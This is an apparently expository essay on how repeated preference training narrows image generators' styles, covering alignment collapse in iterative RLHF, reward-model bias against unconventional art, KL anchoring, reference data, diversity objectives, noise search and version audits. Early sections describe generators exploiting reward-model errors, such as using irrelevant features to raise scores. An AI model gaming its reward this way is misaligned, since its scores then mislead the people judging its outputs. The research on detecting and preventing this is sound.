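Old ratings may be a poor guide to new pictures, but rating the new pictures every round can also go wrong, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Training moves the generator toward outputs that the reward model overrates. The next ratings expose the error and the company refits the reward model, but by then the generator has moved. A reward model with limited capacity may also correct one error by making another elsewhere, which the next version of the generator then exploits. They call a persistent failure of this kind alignment collapse.

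Their explanation is that ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the generator's outputs determine what the next reward model will learn. Let θ be the generator's settings and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the quantity that the generator's training maximises, the average reward minus the KL penalty. L(θ, φ) is the reward model's average error on the generator's outputs, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that minimises this error. A generator trained with the next refit in mind would maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)), whose gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, has two parts:

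full gradient = ∇θJ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇φJ

where dφ*/dθ = −[∇²φφL]⁻¹ ∇²φθL

The first part, ∇θJ, describes how a change in the generator affects its score under the current reward model. Ordinary RLHF follows only this part. The second part describes how the same change affects the score by altering the refitted reward model. In the expression for dφ*/dθ, the factor ∇²φθL measures how a change in the generator shifts the gradient of L with respect to the reward model's parameters. The inverse matrix converts this shift into a change in the parameters, which is smaller where the ratings determine them more firmly.

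Gauthier and colleagues expect that training a generator to account for its own future scores will make it less likely to produce pictures that the reward model overrates. People will rate such pictures poorly, and the refitted reward model will then score similar pictures lower. This argument assumes that the generator cannot change the raters' taste.

Their proposed correction, foresighted policy optimisation or FPO, adds an estimate of the second part to each output's reward. If people gave every output a numerical rating U, a simplified version would be

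correction = −(r − U) × ‖∇φr‖²

Here r is the reward model's score. The correction is negative for overrated outputs and positive for underrated ones, and it is largest where a new rating would change the reward model most. A company doesn't know U for outputs that nobody has rated, so Gauthier and colleagues also offer a "lookahead" version that estimates the error by comparing the last two reward models. If the latest refit lowered an output's score, this version treats the score as still too high.

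In their simplest toy run, each output was a list of 50 numbers, and only the first three affected how much people liked it. People liked an output most when all three were 2. The reward model could only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, so it could not represent a peak, much like the simple reward model for gloss. Over 300 steps of ordinary training, the generator increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers to raise its score, while people liked its outputs less. With the correction, the outputs came close to the ideal, but the correction used the true value of U. The reward model also learned only from the newest output at each step, which is an extreme form of discarding old ratings.

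A second artificial experiment suggests simpler remedies. Ordinary training again failed to reach the ideal when the reward model was a small neural network with 32 units per layer, but a larger network with 256 units per layer largely removed the problem. Increasing the number of recent outputs used to train the reward model from 1 to 500 did not consistently help, but using the whole history brought ordinary training close to the ideal. These results agree with Wolf and colleagues' findings about pooling. A company would do well to try a more capable reward model and a complete rating history before using FPO.

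Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 steps. At each step the model wrote eight answers to a prompt, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. They compared the trained models on 817 questions that test truthfulness, using another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the judge.

| Comparison with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate excluding ties (%) |
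|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the simulated raters' preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |

The larger gain is hard to interpret because that version of FPO got the simulated raters' judgments on all eight answers before choosing one, while ordinary training relied on the reward model. Some of the advantage may come from this extra information. The lookahead version did not get these judgments, and it tied with ordinary training on almost half the questions. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different margin.

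In this experiment, a frozen copy of Llama simulated the raters by choosing whichever answer was more predictable to it, while the final judge compared answers on truthfulness. The win rates therefore show that FPO gave somewhat more truthful answers in this setting, but they don't directly measure how well the model satisfied its raters, and they don't measure variety at all.

### How reward models score unconventional art

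HPSv3, a public reward model for images, gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical attractive AI images get about 10 to 15. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports this as an example of what happens when developers treat average taste as a universal standard. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a technical report on AI models for physical machines, still uses HPSv3 as a measure of image quality.

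Other art also scored low. A flower study by Renoir scored 8.44 and a work by the pop artist Peter Max scored 2.43, while ordinary pictures by the image generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98. About 10,000 real artworks scored significantly lower than AI-generated images, and some reward models ranked the artworks below the output of early image generators.

Low scores for famous paintings don't prove that a reward model is wrong, since many people might prefer a glossy landscape to *The Scream*. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested pictures that fit an explicit request. They used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to include effects that raters usually dislike, such as dim light, faded colours or a bleak mood. Several generators each made one picture from every original caption and one from its rewritten version. The researchers used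 a large vision-language model to pick which picture in each pair better fitted the rewritten prompt, and its choices agreed well with people's.

The researchers then gave the rewritten prompt and both pictures to several scoring models. HPSv3 scored the better-fitting picture higher only 38 percent of the time, worse than guessing. One prompt described a barely visible red bus on a dark street that evoked loneliness. HPSv3 gave 11.89 to a picture that matched it and 14.56 to the conventional picture made from the original caption.

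CLIP-L and BLIP-L, two models that match images with text and were not trained on human preferences, chose correctly 91 and 97 percent of the time. The rewritten prompts were therefore not too complicated for such models. Not every reward model failed either, since PickScore, which was also trained on people's choices, was right 85 percent of the time. The reported scores imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so these figures mostly show how often each model chose it.

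Training on such scores can pass the problem to the generator. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux further trained on HPSv2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3, and on a measure of how well images fit their prompts. In about 64 percent of cases, its picture for the unconventional prompt fitted that prompt no better than its picture for the ordinary caption did. If a company collected the next round of ratings on DanceFlux's output, raters would see few successful dark or faded pictures, even when users had asked for them.

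One objection is that HPSv3 learned mainly from photographs and AI images, so its scores for paintings may be unreliable rather than biased. Guo and colleagues reply that any generator trained on low scores for a style will avoid that style, whatever caused the scores. But a company still needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If the low scores come from distribution shift, collecting ratings of more paintings should help. Reweighting old ratings would help only if they already included enough similar pictures.

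Others may object that blur and darkness are simply flaws, and that a default style should please most users. Guo and colleagues answer that only one of the twelve qualities they varied, clarity, could count as technical, and that photographers also blur pictures on purpose. Their argument is strongest when the user has asked for the effect and weaker for open prompts, where the generator has to choose a default and the majority's taste is a reasonable place to start.

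A company can find out which problem it has by showing people the request and the two bus pictures. If they choose the lonely one, the reward model is wrong, and more ratings of such pictures could correct it. If they choose the bright one anyway, the reward model is predicting their choices accurately, and the company would have to ask raters a different question, such as which picture better matches what the user wanted.

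## Updating the generator without losing its range

Even accurate ratings move the generator toward whatever users like best, so a company that wants to keep its other styles has to limit the update. In the three-style example, glossy, painterly and odd pictures start at 50, 30 and 20 percent, with rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The average reward is 0.31 at the start and would be 0.50 if every picture were glossy. Narrowing the range can therefore add at most 0.19, and the company gives up part of that gain when it protects variety. Users shown one picture from the original generator and one from the all-glossy generator would pick the all-glossy generator's picture about 55 percent of the time.

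### Which model the penalty measures from

A company training its tenth version has to decide whether the KL penalty's starting model is the first version or the ninth. With fixed rewards, the best solutions for the two choices are

penalty measured from the first version: p(x) after t versions ∝ first p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

penalty measured from the previous version: p(x) after t versions ∝ first p(x) × exp(t × r(x)/β)

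The number of versions, t, appears only in the second formula. At β = 1, a generator anchored to the first version stays at 59 percent glossy, 26 percent painterly and 14 percent odd, however many versions the company trains. A generator anchored to the previous version is 97 percent glossy after ten versions, the same share as after ten rounds of selection.

The drift is easy to miss because every step is small. In the example, each version diverges from the previous one by at most about 0.02, but the tenth diverges from the first by 0.56. A company that compares each release only with the previous one would approve all ten.

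Anchoring to the first version leaves the average reward at 0.35 instead of 0.49. In direct comparisons, users would prefer the narrower generator's picture about 53 percent of the time. Anchoring can do much more harm when the first model is poor. *ARMOR* (2026), which trains language models on reasoning tasks, uses the best model so far as the starting point of its penalty, and reports that anchoring to the base model made performance fall rapidly. Moving the starting point also produced most of the gain in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments. These tasks reward better answers, but a company that makes pictures may also want to keep several good styles.

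An update can include both penalties. If β₁ multiplies the divergence from the first version and β₂ the divergence from the previous one, the formulas imply that the mix settles where it would with the β₁ penalty alone, and that the β₂ penalty only makes each step smaller. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 4, each update moves the mix a fifth of the remaining distance, on a logarithmic scale, toward 59, 26 and 14 percent.

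### Why dropping a style costs so little

*ARMOR* points out that the usual KL penalty does not directly penalize a generator for losing outputs that the starting model made. The forward KL divergence grows when the new generator drops some of these outputs, because it averages over the starting model's outputs instead of the new generator's.

Between rounds ten and twenty of the three-style loop, the share of odd pictures falls from about 0.3 percent to 0.002 percent. The forward divergence from the first version rises from 1.24 to 3.11, while the usual divergence rises only from 0.56 to 0.68. The usual divergence can never exceed 0.69 in this example because glossy pictures started at half the output. *ARMOR* trains with the usual penalty but tracks both measures, and an image company could do the same if it sorts its pictures by style.

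The penalty can also act too late during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, assuming exact calculations and no interference between outputs. The penalty has to be weak to allow a large improvement, but a weak penalty also lets training lower the probability of the best outputs, and it counteracts this strongly only after that probability has fallen exponentially. A real training run may stop long before it reaches the best solution given by the formula.

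*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that the pressure to narrow comes from maximising average reward. A KL penalty merely opposes that pressure, so it needs careful tuning to work. In the three-style example, for instance, even a penalty measured from the first version allows 97 percent glossy pictures at β = 0.1.

### Mixing in reference data

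Training on reference data has much the same effect as a forward KL penalty, because the generator has a high loss on any reference picture to which it gives little probability. This training needs only the pictures themselves, so a company can reuse its reference data with a completely new model, even if it can't calculate how probable a picture was under the old one.

Suppose a fraction η of each round's training data consists of users' picks and the rest is reference data. If the generator learns this mix perfectly, each style's share of its output is at least 1 − η times that style's share of the reference data, even if users never pick it. For example, if half the training data is reference data and 20 percent of the reference data is odd pictures, odd pictures cannot fall below 10 percent of the output.

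Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on the total drift. They write λ for the ratio of picked outputs to reference outputs and K for the number of candidates. If the loop starts from the reference mix and λ is below 1/(K − 1), then in every round

KL(generator ‖ reference) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The limit exists because selecting from K candidates can multiply an output's probability by at most K in one round. If enough reference data is mixed with the selected outputs, these increases cannot compound indefinitely. With two candidates, more than half the data must be reference data. With four, the share must exceed three quarters, and with very many candidates the result is not useful.

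They also tested adding reference data to the CIFAR-10 loop that rewarded a classifier's confidence. Training on picks alone had made the ten classes increasingly unequal. With two real images for every picked one, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. This ratio, λ = ½, satisfies the condition only when each pick is made from a pair. The limit on divergence is then 0.69, the same as the divergence from dropping half the repertoire, so the proof allows far more narrowing than the experiment showed.

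Wei and colleagues give an exact result for many candidates and fixed taste. The long-run share of an output is

p(x) = (1 − η) × reference share of x × Z / [Z − η × exp(r(x))]

where Z is the generator's long-run average of exp(r), which has to make the shares add up to 1. In the three-style example with η = ½, Z is about 1.438. The glossy share is then 0.25 × 1.438 / (1.438 − 0.824), or about 59 percent. The table gives the result for other amounts of reference data in the original mix.

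| Reference data in each round (%) | Glossy (%) | Painterly (%) | Odd (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 85.4 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 70.8 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 58.6 | 26.1 | 15.3 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 53.0 | 28.7 | 18.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 0.31 |

Using 10 percent reference data lowers average reward by only 0.05 and stops both minority styles from disappearing. Using 50 percent reference data and penalizing KL divergence from the first version at β = 1 give almost the same mix of styles and almost the same drop in average reward.

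Reference data can also repair a generator that has already narrowed. If the company starts using half reference data after ten rounds without any, the odd share rises from 0.3 percent to about 10 percent in the next version and about 13 percent in the one after. A KL penalty measured from the narrowed version would keep pulling the generator toward the narrowed mix.

Human-made work can introduce styles that the first version lacked. Suppose 1 percent of the reference data is woodcuts, users give them a reward of 2, and the other styles keep their original proportions. If reference data makes up half of the training data, woodcuts settle at about 39 percent of the output. Woodcuts nearly replaced the other styles in the earlier example of exploration without reference data, but they can't do so here because the company keeps supplying those styles.

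### Buying the cheapest sufficient reference data

Some reference data is expensive. A company may have millions of glossy photographs but have to commission woodcuts. Wei and colleagues describe how to choose the amount and content of the reference data so that each protected category keeps a minimum share at the lowest cost.

Their method assumes the worst case, in which users' picks contain nothing from the protected categories. The reference data then has to supply the full minimum for each category. If frogs must make up 8 percent of the output and one third of the training data is reference data, frogs must make up at least 24 percent of that third. For any given amount of reference data, finding the cheapest mix that meets these minimums is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The company repeats the calculation for different amounts and chooses the cheapest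 result.

One experiment tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who initially preferred airplanes and whose tastes drifted slowly during the run. The aim was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 percent or more. Images of these classes cost 25 to 30 units each, while images of airplanes and cars cost 1.

| Reference data | Share of training data (%) | Cost per round | Smallest protected class after 20 rounds (%) |
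|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50 | 41,000 | 5.9 |
| All classes equally | 80 | 65,600 | 9.7 |
| Chosen by the method | 33 | 44,043 | 8.4 |

The chosen mix met the target for about a third less than the equal mix that also met it. The saving may be smaller, because an equal mix with a share of reference data between the two tested might also have been enough. Linear interpolation between the two results suggests that about 67 percent reference data would have met the target for roughly 55,000 units.

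The mix with the least reference data protects only the classes the company has listed. When four protected classes get 8 percent each, they take up 32 of the 33 percentage points of reference data. Birds, cats, deer and dogs get almost none, so they stay in the output only if users keep picking them. A company that uses the method has to decide in advance which styles it wants to protect.

The worst-case assumption can also lead the company to buy more reference pictures than it needs. If it wants odd pictures to stay above 10 percent in the three-style example, the method would require at least 10 percent of the training data to be odd reference pictures. With exactly that amount and no other reference data, the output would settle at 25 percent odd and 75 percent glossy, because users also pick some of the odd pictures they see. About 4 percent would be enough to keep the odd share at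 10 percent. In both cases, the painterly style disappears because the reference data includes no painterly pictures.

### When the reward model itself prefers one look

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) define preference mode collapse as a generator's tendency to settle on a few kinds of high-scoring pictures, such as glossy ones or ones with nearly identical faces. They blame the reward model's biases, which training exaggerates.

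DivGenBench measures a generator's range with 3,200 prompts, divided equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones. Each prompt specifies an attribute, such as a minimalist style or a black-and-white photograph. The benchmark therefore tests whether a generator can still produce variety on request. A generator could do well on it and still use the same style for every prompt that doesn't specify one.

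Their method, D²-Align, changes the reward. HPS-v2.1, the reward model they used, turns the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers and scores how closely the two lists point in the same direction. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture. Instead of looking for the right words by hand, they learned an adjustment b to the prompt's list of numbers, e:

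adjusted prompt = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

The vectors e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, each rescaled to length 1. The first stage freezes the generator and sets b to raise the adjusted scores of its pictures. The second stage freezes b and trains the generator on the adjusted scores. It isn't obvious why this should reduce the bias toward gloss. One plausible reason is that the untrained generator's pictures are less exaggerated, so a score that favours them is less likely to favour gloss.

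The table compares the image generator FLUX.1 Dev before training with four versions trained using HPS-v2.1. Higher is better in every column.

| Generator | HPS-v2.1 | Separate aesthetic score | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untrained | 0.310 | 6.417 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 6.068 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 5.888 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
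| SRPO | 0.296 | 6.614 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 6.450 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO got the highest score from the reward model but lost about three quarters of its style coverage, despite its KL penalty. Chen and colleagues criticise that penalty for needing extensive manual tuning and slowing down training. D²-Align scored 0.024 lower than Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1, but it did better on the separate aesthetic score and on variety, and it had the best win rate in their user study. If part of a high score comes from the reward model's bias, losing that part may not make the outputs any worse for users.

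A second reward helped some of the other methods. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, Flow-GRPO's style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its HPS-v2.1 score fell to 0.343. Flow-GRPO still covered fewer styles than the untrained model.

D²-Align corrects a bias in the reward model, so it would not stop the narrowing in the three-style example, where users actually prefer glossy pictures. The experiments also trained each generator only once, rather than retraining it on new ratings of its outputs.

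### Giving unusual work more weight

A company can also reward variety in the training objective. Researchers have tried this mostly on stories and other creative text, often by changing DPO, which trains a generator directly on comparisons. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), Chung and colleagues (2025) add the preferred response's diversity score to the DPO penalty. *Creative Preference Optimization* adds further scores for novelty and surprise, because psychologists consider an idea creative only if it is new, surprising and good.

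Suppose the company multiplies the penalty for each pair by a weight that depends on which picture won. The score gap that training learns between glossy and odd pictures is then

learned gap = true gap + log(weight when glossy wins / weight when odd wins)

The true gap is 0.5. If wins by odd pictures count 1.65 times as much as wins by glossy ones, the learned gap is zero and the ratio between the styles stops changing. Glossy pictures still take over if the fixed weight is smaller, but more slowly, and odd pictures take over if it is larger.

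The mix of styles can settle if the company updates the weights as styles become rarer. If each style's weight is 1 divided by its current share, the three styles settle at 43, 32 and 26 percent. This mix is more varied than the original generator's, but its average reward is 0.28, lower than before training. Weights that rise more gently with rarity would preserve less variety but reduce the average reward by less.

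*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related change, which divides each output's reward by the output's current probability so that outputs end up appearing in proportion to their rewards. A company could not apply this directly to Bradley-Terry scores because they have no fixed zero point. The odd style, with a score of 0, would disappear, but if the company added 1 to every score, it would settle at 27 percent of outputs. Using exp(r) as the reward avoids this problem and gives the same 43, 32 and 26 percent as above.

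A method that rewards rarity alone would encourage mistakes, such as a person drawn with three arms, as well as minority styles. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore promotes diversity only among high-quality outputs, and lets developers choose how to measure diversity and how much weight it gets relative to quality. For example, a company could take several stories that readers liked and use the least typical one as the preferred example. The paper reports that both quality and diversity improved on several creative tasks. If so, the loss of variety in ordinary training was not producing better ratings.

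Other methods give the model a wider range before or alongside preference training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a base model on varied creative writing. The model loses the ability to follow instructions in this step, so the researchers restore it by adding back a scaled part of the difference between the original instruction-following model and its base. Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that can write in more styles.

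Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, teach a language model to insert a marker that makes the following passage freer and more like a base model's writing. Human annotators rated the model's stories as more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models 70.3 percent of the time. Its output was at least as diverse as that of systems that combine several models, and the paper reports no loss of quality. A company could use the marker when a prompt leaves the style open and omit it when a user wants something conventional.

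These results come from single rounds of training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that research on the side effects of preference training rarely examines creative writing, and that most studies that do compare only a base model with one finished model. Such comparisons provide little evidence about whether a diversity term still works after the company has used it for ten versions.

### Choosing the starting noise

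A company can make its generator's pictures more varied without retraining anything. A diffusion model begins with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Once a generator has narrowed, many noise patterns lead to nearly the same picture, so four random patterns often give four similar candidates.

In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) search for noise patterns that lead to different pictures. They generate four pictures, score the set for variety and each picture for quality, and calculate how to change the noise to improve both. They repeat this several times without changing the generator. Another term in the objective keeps the noise close to the kind the generator expects.

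In *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization*, Kim, Um and Ye (2025) adjust the noise before generation begins. They take the model's rough one-step guess at each final picture and push these guesses apart, while pulling each one toward its original version so that it still fits the prompt.

Both papers report the Vendi score, roughly the number of clearly different pictures in a set. Its maximum is the size of the set, which was four for Harrington and colleagues and three to five for Kim and colleagues.

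| Study and generator | Vendi score before | After | Quality score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, SDXL-Turbo | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.284 | 0.292 |
| Harrington and colleagues, Flux.1 schnell | 2.01 | 2.75 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| Kim and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.79 | 21.51 | 21.38 |
| Kim and colleagues, SDXL | 2.84 | 2.90 | 22.48 | 22.39 |
| Kim and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 | 4.22 | 4.26 | 22.58 | 22.56 |

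Harrington and colleagues measured quality with HPSv2 and Kim and colleagues used PickScore, so their quality scores are not comparable, but both found small losses in quality. SDXL-Turbo reached a perfect Vendi score of 4.00 partly because the run optimised something very close to that score. However, its score on DreamSim, a measure of visual difference that the run did not optimise, also rose from 0.262 to 0.457.

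The search takes extra computation. Each step took about a third of a second with SDXL-Turbo. Six steps, or about 2 seconds, were enough to beat a method that takes 11 seconds to generate 64 candidates and keep the most varied four. Using pink noise, which is stronger in broad patterns than in fine detail, takes less computation. Without any search, it raised the Vendi score from 2.01 to 2.21 on Flux.1 schnell, while HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.297.

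Because the generator doesn't change, this approach can find only pictures that some noise pattern still produces. After ten rounds of the three-style loop, about one picture in 380 is odd, and a search may well find one. If the generator can no longer produce woodcuts at all, a search won't recover them, and the company needs reference data.

Varied candidates can also slow the narrowing of later versions if the company trains on users' picks. Suppose every set contained one glossy, one painterly and one odd picture. Users would pick them 43, 32 and 26 percent of the time, whatever the generator's usual mix of styles. A version trained on those picks would keep all three styles. Neither paper tested this. For it to work, the noise search would have to reliably produce candidates in different styles, not just with different poses and backgrounds.

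### When outside data comes from other platforms

Reference data preserves the generator's range only if it is more varied than what the loop produces. Web data increasingly includes pictures that other platforms generated and their users selected. Suppose half of a company's training data is reference data, but half of that reference data comes from platforms whose output is already 97 percent glossy. The three-style mix then settles at 79 percent glossy, 14 percent painterly and 7 percent odd. The odd share would be twice as high if the reference data included no pictures from those platforms.

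Other platforms' pictures can increase one generator's variety while making the platforms more alike. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, model a network of generators that train on real data of their own and on one another's outputs. When the exchange is symmetric and learning is accurate, they prove that

variance between generators ≤ variance between their real data / (1 + λμ)²

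λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. Suppose two companies' own data is 80 and 20 percent glossy, and each trains its generator on half its own data and half an equal mix of both generators' outputs. Then λ and μ are both 1, and the generators' outputs settle at 65 and 35 percent glossy. Each generator's output is more evenly mixed than its company's own data, but the difference between the two companies has halved. A user who dislikes one company's style therefore gains less by switching to the other.

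In experiments on CIFAR-10, four generators with different real data generally became more alike when they exchanged more images or were more densely connected. Nobody selected the images, so the experiments isolate the effect of exchange from that of users' taste.

The warm and cool image generators in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* also trained on half real images and half picked images, some of which came from the other generator. The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 more picked images per round, which raised the picked share to 60 percent. With these extra images, its average reward rose when no more than 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, but fell in the setting with the largest one-sided dependence on the cool generator.

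A company whose ratings fall might add more picked images, which in that situation would make matters worse. It should first find out where the picks came from. The safest reference data are human work of known origin and outputs the company saved from its own first version, since neither changes when other platforms release a new model.

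## Measuring whether the house style has narrowed between versions

A company that has kept pictures from its first version can compare them with its latest ones to see whether its pictures have become more alike. It first has to decide what "more alike" means, because a generator can become more uniform in one respect and more flexible in another.

### Three kinds of variety

Within-prompt variety is how much the outputs differ when the generator answers the same open prompt many times. It is low if a user asks for "a harbour" four times and gets the same sunset each time. Cross-prompt similarity is what outputs for different prompts share apart from their subject, such as the same golden light on a harbour, a wedding and a dragon. Reachable range is the set of styles the generator can produce on request.

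Suppose version 1 answers every open prompt with equal numbers of glossy and painterly pictures. Version 2 makes every portrait glossy and every landscape painterly. Its variety in style within each prompt has fallen to zero, but if half the prompts ask for portraits and half for landscapes, two pictures from different prompts still differ in style about half the time. Version 3 makes everything glossy by default but produces a convincing woodcut on request, so it has the narrowest default of the three and possibly the widest range.

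Midjourney has shown a similar combination. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examines "default images", look-alike pictures that Midjourney produces for unrelated prompts, often short ones with words unknown to the model, such as "kinkku", Finnish for ham. Adding "in the style of cubism" or "oil on canvas" changed the default image just as it would change any other picture.

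A generator can also produce a requested style while keeping some of its own. *IMAGINE-E* (2025), an evaluation of several image generators, found that all of them could make pictures in an isometric anime style, but that Midjourney's often had more conventional aesthetic appeal. In Guo and colleagues' tests, generators trained on aesthetic scores often missed the requested look altogether.

All three quantities depend on the prompts. *Generative AI and the History of Architecture* (2023) reports that Midjourney repeated one distinct motif when asked for Gothic buildings, while its Roman buildings varied much more in motif and rendering. The paper adds that historians would usually want a clear and specific picture of a style. Low variety is mainly a problem when the prompt leaves something open.

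### Scoring a set of outputs

Most measures of variety start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to each output so that similar outputs get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The simplest measure averages over all pairs in a set:

mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity)

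The Vendi score, the rough count of different pictures used in the noise-search studies, comes from the same similarities. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it through the eigenvalues λ of the n × n table of similarities, after dividing every entry by n:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For two pictures with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. The score would be 1 if the pictures were identical and 2 if their similarity were 0.

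*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores whose order controls how much rare outputs count. Order 0 counts every kind of output equally, order 1 is the original score, and order 2 depends mostly on the common kinds. The table applies these measures to the three-style example, treating pictures in the same style as identical and the styles as completely different.

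| Rounds completed | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi, order 0 | Vendi, order 1 | Vendi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 3 | 2.80 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.62 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 3 | 1.16 | 1.07 |

The order 0 score stays at 3 because the odd style's share never reaches zero. A company that sampled 100 pictures after ten rounds would have a 23 percent chance of seeing one in the odd style, so it would usually measure 2. Every version also needs the same number of samples, because sample size limits the Vendi score.

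Mean pairwise distance can be higher for a generator with fewer styles. Suppose one generator produces two completely different styles in equal numbers, and another produces ten styles in equal numbers, each at a distance of 0.5 from the others. The mean distance is 0.50 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Their Vendi scores are in the opposite order, at 2.0 and 5.3.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on collections whose correct order by diversity they knew. They varied the number of categories, how evenly items fell into them, and how different the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial points, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half, and they advise against using it. Their first choice is graph entropy, which links the embeddings into a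 network before scoring them, and their second is the original Vendi score. The tests didn't include pictures, but the example above suggests that mean pairwise distance would have the same weakness there.

None of the 21 measures responded to only one kind of change. A company therefore can't tell from a lower Vendi score whether styles have disappeared, become rarer or become more alike. It would have to look at the pictures or count the styles to find out.

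The choice of embedding matters as much as the formula. When Su and colleagues used an embedding that captures writing style, the measures could no longer detect variety in topic. An image company risks the opposite, because an embedding built to recognise subjects may place a glossy picture of a harbour right next to a painterly one. Before relying on an embedding, the company can check that it places the glossy harbour closer to a glossy picture of a dog than to the painterly harbour.

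High diversity scores can mislead too, because malformed pictures add to the measured variety. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore treats a Vendi score close to the original model's as the best result, and reports scores on both raw pixels and embeddings. That target makes sense for checking a single update, but a company that wants to make a narrow generator more varied would have to check quality separately.

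To measure reachable range, the company can ask the generator for each style on a fixed list and record how often judges recognise the requested style. This test can't detect the loss of a style that isn't on the list. The company also shouldn't use its own reward model as the judge, given how badly HPSv3 did at this in Guo and colleagues' tests.

### Guessing the version from the output

In another test, the company trains a program called a classifier to predict which version made a picture. It trains the classifier on pictures from one set of prompts and tests it on pictures from another, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising subjects. If the classifier does no better than chance, the test has found no difference between the versions.

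Success shows that the versions differ, but not that one is narrower. If p and q are the shares of each style in two versions' output, and both versions supply half the pictures, the best accuracy that anyone could get from style alone is

best accuracy = ½ + ¼ × Σ |p − q|

In the three-style example, this measure gives 73 percent when comparing the first version with the one after ten rounds. It would give the same result if the generator had gone from narrow to wide. Between rounds nine and ten it gives 50.6 percent, barely better than chance, even though the loop still occasionally removes a style. Two equally narrow versions, one always glossy and the other always painterly, would give 100 percent.

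Real classifiers can also use clues that have nothing to do with variety. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), which compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, found that the second often put white borders or frames around its pictures. A classifier could often tell those versions apart from the edges alone. The company should at least resize and compress all the pictures the same way, then check which features the classifier relies on.

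The method in that paper is more informative because it describes the differences in words. A program proposed differences using one set of prompts, and the researchers then checked them on pictures from 10,000 other prompts. One was that version 2 had more vibrant, contrasting colours. Average saturation was indeed higher, by 2 percent on the first set and 5 percent on the second. A company could use this method to identify the features of its house style and then measure how often each appears.

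### Running the audit

A version audit could work as follows.

1. Write the prompts before looking at any pictures. Include open prompts, such as "a harbour", and prompts that ask for a style, such as "a harbour as a woodcut".
2. Generate the same number of pictures per prompt from each version, including the first, and save them all with their settings.
3. Generate a second batch from one version, to see how much the measures change when nothing else has.
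4. Calculate within-prompt variety, cross-prompt similarity and reachable range separately.
5. Have people sort a shuffled sample without telling them which version made which picture.

The company should run the audit once with the default settings, because that's what most users see, and once with every optional feature that affects the output turned off or fixed. On Midjourney, these include personal profiles and the stylize, chaos, weird, exp and raw settings. Even a fixed setting may have different effects in two versions. For example, the same random seed won't give matching pictures if the company has changed the model's design.

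Some features don't use the version the user selected. According to *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026), a web guide, version 7 renders version 8 jobs that include a certain kind of reference image. The guide also reports that version 8.1 became the default on 10 June 2026 and version 8.2 on 24 July, when Midjourney retired the version 8.0 alpha. Anyone who wanted to compare 8.0 with its successors had to save its pictures by then.

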